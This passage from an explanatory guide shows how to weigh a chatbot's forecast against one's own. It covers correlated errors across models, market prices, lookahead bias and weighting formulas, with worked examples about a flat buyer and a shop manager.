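Asking a second chatbot may improve a forecast only slightly, because the two are likely to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate chatbots cuts the typical error by about 6%, compared with 29% if their errors were unrelated.

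Models that reason differently could still have errors with a correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined the error as the stated probability minus the outcome, so the same chance outcome affects every forecaster's error. If each event had a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters typically missed that by 15 points, independently of each other, their errors would have a correlation of 0.92. Better evidence of a common fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove this shared bias.

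Newer models may not be more independent of one another. On factual questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

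A second chatbot helps most when its forecasts are accurate but tend to differ from the first one's. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, yet the best team lost 1.7 points when it was dropped, compared with less than 0.1 when either GPT-5 or Gemini was dropped. These gaps are small for 113 questions and are reported without margins of error, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

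A market price is usually a better second source. Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The market was more accurate than the system, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.126, but the best mixture gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106. A system that is less accurate than the market can therefore still deserve substantial weight. Its disagreement with the market may be most informative when the price is near 50%. In *TimeSeek* (2026), models competed best against markets at such prices and worst against those priced close to certainty.

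This works only if the chatbot has not already copied the market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models given market prices stayed close to them. Few cities have a market in future house prices, so the flat buyer would look for a projection from a central bank or a government forecaster. She should also ask the chatbot which published forecasts it used, and read them.

### Estimating the two errors

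Testing a chatbot on past years can understate its typical error, because it may remember what happened. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents tests for this problem in economic forecasts, and none of the models tried passed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) found that a model's forecasts of share returns and company investment looked more accurate where it was more likely to recall the outcome. That advantage faded for dates after its training data ended. According to research that Metaculus cites, telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not fix the problem.

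A fair check is to switch off web search and ask the chatbot about results published after its training data ended. The buyer could ask for last year's price growth in 20 cities and compare the answers with the official figures. One surprise, such as a jump in interest rates, would affect all 20 cities, so they provide less evidence than 20 separate years would. The chatbot may also do better with search than without it.

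A typical error calculated from only a few cases is very uncertain. If the chatbot's misses follow a bell curve and five of them give a typical error of 3 points, its true typical error could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 7.4. For a buyer whose own error is 4 points, the right weight for the chatbot's forecast could then be anywhere from 0.82 down to 0.23. With 20 separate cases, the range would be 0.75 down to 0.46. If she can't check the chatbot at all, she can average the two forecasts unless one forecaster is clearly much better.

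She also needs to know her own typical error. If she has no past forecasts to score, she can use the error of a simple rule, such as forecasting the five-year average, which was off by nearly 4 points in the example above.

### Combining the numbers

The buyer expects 2%, with a typical error of 4 points. The chatbot says 6%, and she has checked its error at 3 points. If the errors are unrelated, the weight formula gives

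w = 4² / (4² + 3²) = 16 / 25 = 0.64

and her new estimate is 2 + 0.64 × (6 − 2) = 4.56, or about 4.6%. Its typical error is 2.4 points, smaller than either forecast's alone. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% range runs from about −0.1% to 9.3%, so she should be able to afford the loan even if prices stand still.

The two errors are probably related, since the same jump in interest rates would throw off both forecasts. If their correlation is 0.5, the chatbot's weight rises to 0.77 and the combined forecast rises to 5.1%. The typical error is then 2.9 points, only slightly smaller than the chatbot's own.

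If she had also found an official projection of 3%, with a typical error of 3 points and errors unrelated to those of the other two forecasts, she could have weighted each forecast in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its typical error. Her own 2% would get 22% of the weight and the other two 39% each, for a combined forecast of 4.0%.

Now suppose the chatbot took its 6% from a published consensus that the buyer read last month. She had already combined that figure with her own 2% and moved to 4.6%. The chatbot gives her no new information, so she should stay at 4.6%. The formula for related errors gives the same result. Her estimate already contains 64% of the consensus's error, so the correlation between the two errors is 0.8 and the chatbot's figure gets a weight of 0.

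If she mistakes the 6% for fresh advice, she will compare her 2.4 points with the chatbot's 3, give the 6% a weight of 0.39 and move to 5.1%. Her real typical error will rise only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.5 points. The larger harm is overconfidence, because she will calculate a typical error of 1.9 points and a range of about 1.5% to 8.8%, which wrongly suggests that prices are very unlikely to stand still.

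If she had read the consensus and still wrote 2%, she may instead be trusting the consensus too little. She could match its 3-point error by copying it, so if her forecasts miss by 4 points even after she has considered it, she has been giving it too little weight.

### When two advisers agree

This kind of double counting is worse when forecasts are given in words. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 people. Those who heard two numerical probabilities usually averaged them, but those who heard two verbal ones often became more certain than either adviser, for example by treating two forecasts of "likely" as "very likely". In a study of share prices that Chicago Booth describes, two advisers both said a rise was "rather likely", equivalent to 7 on a ten-point scale. More than 29% of people then chose 8 or higher, compared with about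 10% of those who got numbers. Two low forecasts pushed people's estimates lower, and *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) notes that hearing "rather unlikely" twice moved people towards "quite unlikely".

Two forecasts that agree can justify more certainty than either one alone if they are based on separate evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds and each of two advisers has separate evidence that would raise its chance to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Together, the evidence makes the odds 49 to 9, a chance of about 84%. If both advisers used the same evidence, the chance stays at about 70%.

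Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people distinguish between advisors who have the same evidence and advisors who have separate evidence. In two studies, 241 and 238 people judged a doubles team's chance of winning a tennis match after hearing from one scout and then another. Either both scouts had watched both players or each had watched a different one. In the first study, the second scout made people more certain by 0.38 points on a nine-point scale when the evidence was separate and by 0.22 when it was the same. In the second study, the increases were 0.36 and 0.22. Forecasts in words again had more effect than forecasts in numbers, but the format did not change how much people noticed the difference in evidence.

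So people did partly allow for shared evidence, but only after the researchers had told them exactly who watched whom. Earlier studies, in which the overlap was harder to see, mostly found that people ignored it. The overlap is also hard to see for someone who asks two chatbots, because neither reply shows how much source material the two models share.

When consulting two chatbots, it is safer to ask for percentages than words and to treat agreement as weak confirmation. Suppose a second chatbot also gives the flat buyer a forecast of 6%, with the same 3-point error. If she treated the two forecasts as independent, she would raise her estimate from 4.6% to 5.1%. If their errors had the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found, she should raise it only to 4.7%.

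### What makers of forecasting bots do

Bot makers face the same problem hundreds of times and have their forecasts scored, so their habits are a useful test of these steps. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, prize winners used an average of 1.75 research sources, compared with 1.00 for the others, and 86% of winners combined several forecasts. About 38% of winners kept their probabilities within set limits. Aitchison and colleagues used limits of 5% and 95%.

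Capping extreme forecasts limits the damage from rare, confident errors. Under the logarithmic scoring that Metaculus uses, cutting a 99% forecast to 95% lowers the score slightly when the event happens and raises it a lot when it doesn't. The cut improves the average score if such forecasts fail more than about one time in 40.

Makers also apply statistical corrections, which adjust stated probabilities to fit past outcomes. Metaculus found that one such method, Platt scaling, improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Alur and colleagues' system was too cautious, sometimes giving about 60% where 85% was warranted, and pushing its probabilities away from 50% improved its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Plain chat answers, by contrast, have been found to be overconfident, so a user shouldn't adjust a chatbot's forecast in either direction without a record of how that chatbot's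 past forecasts turned out.

The spring 2026 survey of about 40 bots weakens much of this advice. Bots that combined forecasts did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.19), caps made almost no difference (−0.03), and pushing probabilities away from 50% went with lower scores (−0.30). Checking similar questions or prediction markets had the strongest link to higher scores of any forecasting strategy (+0.34). But none of the 33 features tested was clearly related to scores once Metaculus allowed for the number of tests. One maker came 20th in the autumn with a simple bot, then added crowd forecasts, extra research and statistical adjustments, and fell to about 63rd. Using more forecasters doesn't always help either, since Wilson found that teams of 30 or more bots did worse in the summer than a team of the ten best.

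### Keeping score

Two kinds of evidence support recording forecasts. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned to discount a bad adviser only when they saw the right answers, and one bot maker called automatic scoring the most useful tool of the project. The record should include the date, the model's name, the exact question, the first estimate, the chatbot's figure and the final estimate.

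With enough results, the record gives the best weight directly, without separate estimates of each error:

w = sum of (chatbot − first estimate) × (result − first estimate) / sum of (chatbot − first estimate)²

Say the shop manager's records show these three months of coat sales.

| First estimate | Chatbot's forecast | Coats sold | Top of the formula | Bottom of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
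| 100 | 160 | 130 | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 60² = 3,600 |
| 120 | 100 | 95 | −20 × −25 = 500 | 20² = 400 |
| 90 | 110 | 105 | 20 × 15 = 300 | 20² = 400 |

The weight is 2,600 / 4,400, or 0.59. Used in all three months, it would have made his squared misses as small as possible, and it allows for any relation between his errors and the chatbot's. Three months are far too few to rely on, especially as the first month accounts for most of the total. After two or three years, he could trust the calculated weight more than a guess, if he was still using a similar model.

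### Ways the procedure fails

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The buyer had already absorbed a forecast before writing her own | Her "own" estimate matches a recent headline, and she can't give another reason for it |
| The two forecasts concern different things | The index, area or dates differ when she writes them side by side |
| The chatbot used old information | Its forecast changes sharply when she pastes in the latest figures |
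| The accuracy check measured memory | The chatbot's misses are much larger after its training data ended than before |
| The chatbot repeated a forecast she had already counted | Its figure matches a published one, or moves whenever that one does |
| Too few cases went into the typical errors | Leaving out one case changes the weight a lot |
| The chatbot leans one way | Most of its recorded misses have the same sign |
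| The company has replaced the model | Old questions get noticeably different answers, or recent misses differ in size from earlier ones |
| She adjusted the errors to get the answer she wanted | Her final estimate always ends up near her first one, whatever the chatbot says |
| Something happens that no forecaster considered | Nothing shows beforehand, and every forecast misses in the same direction |
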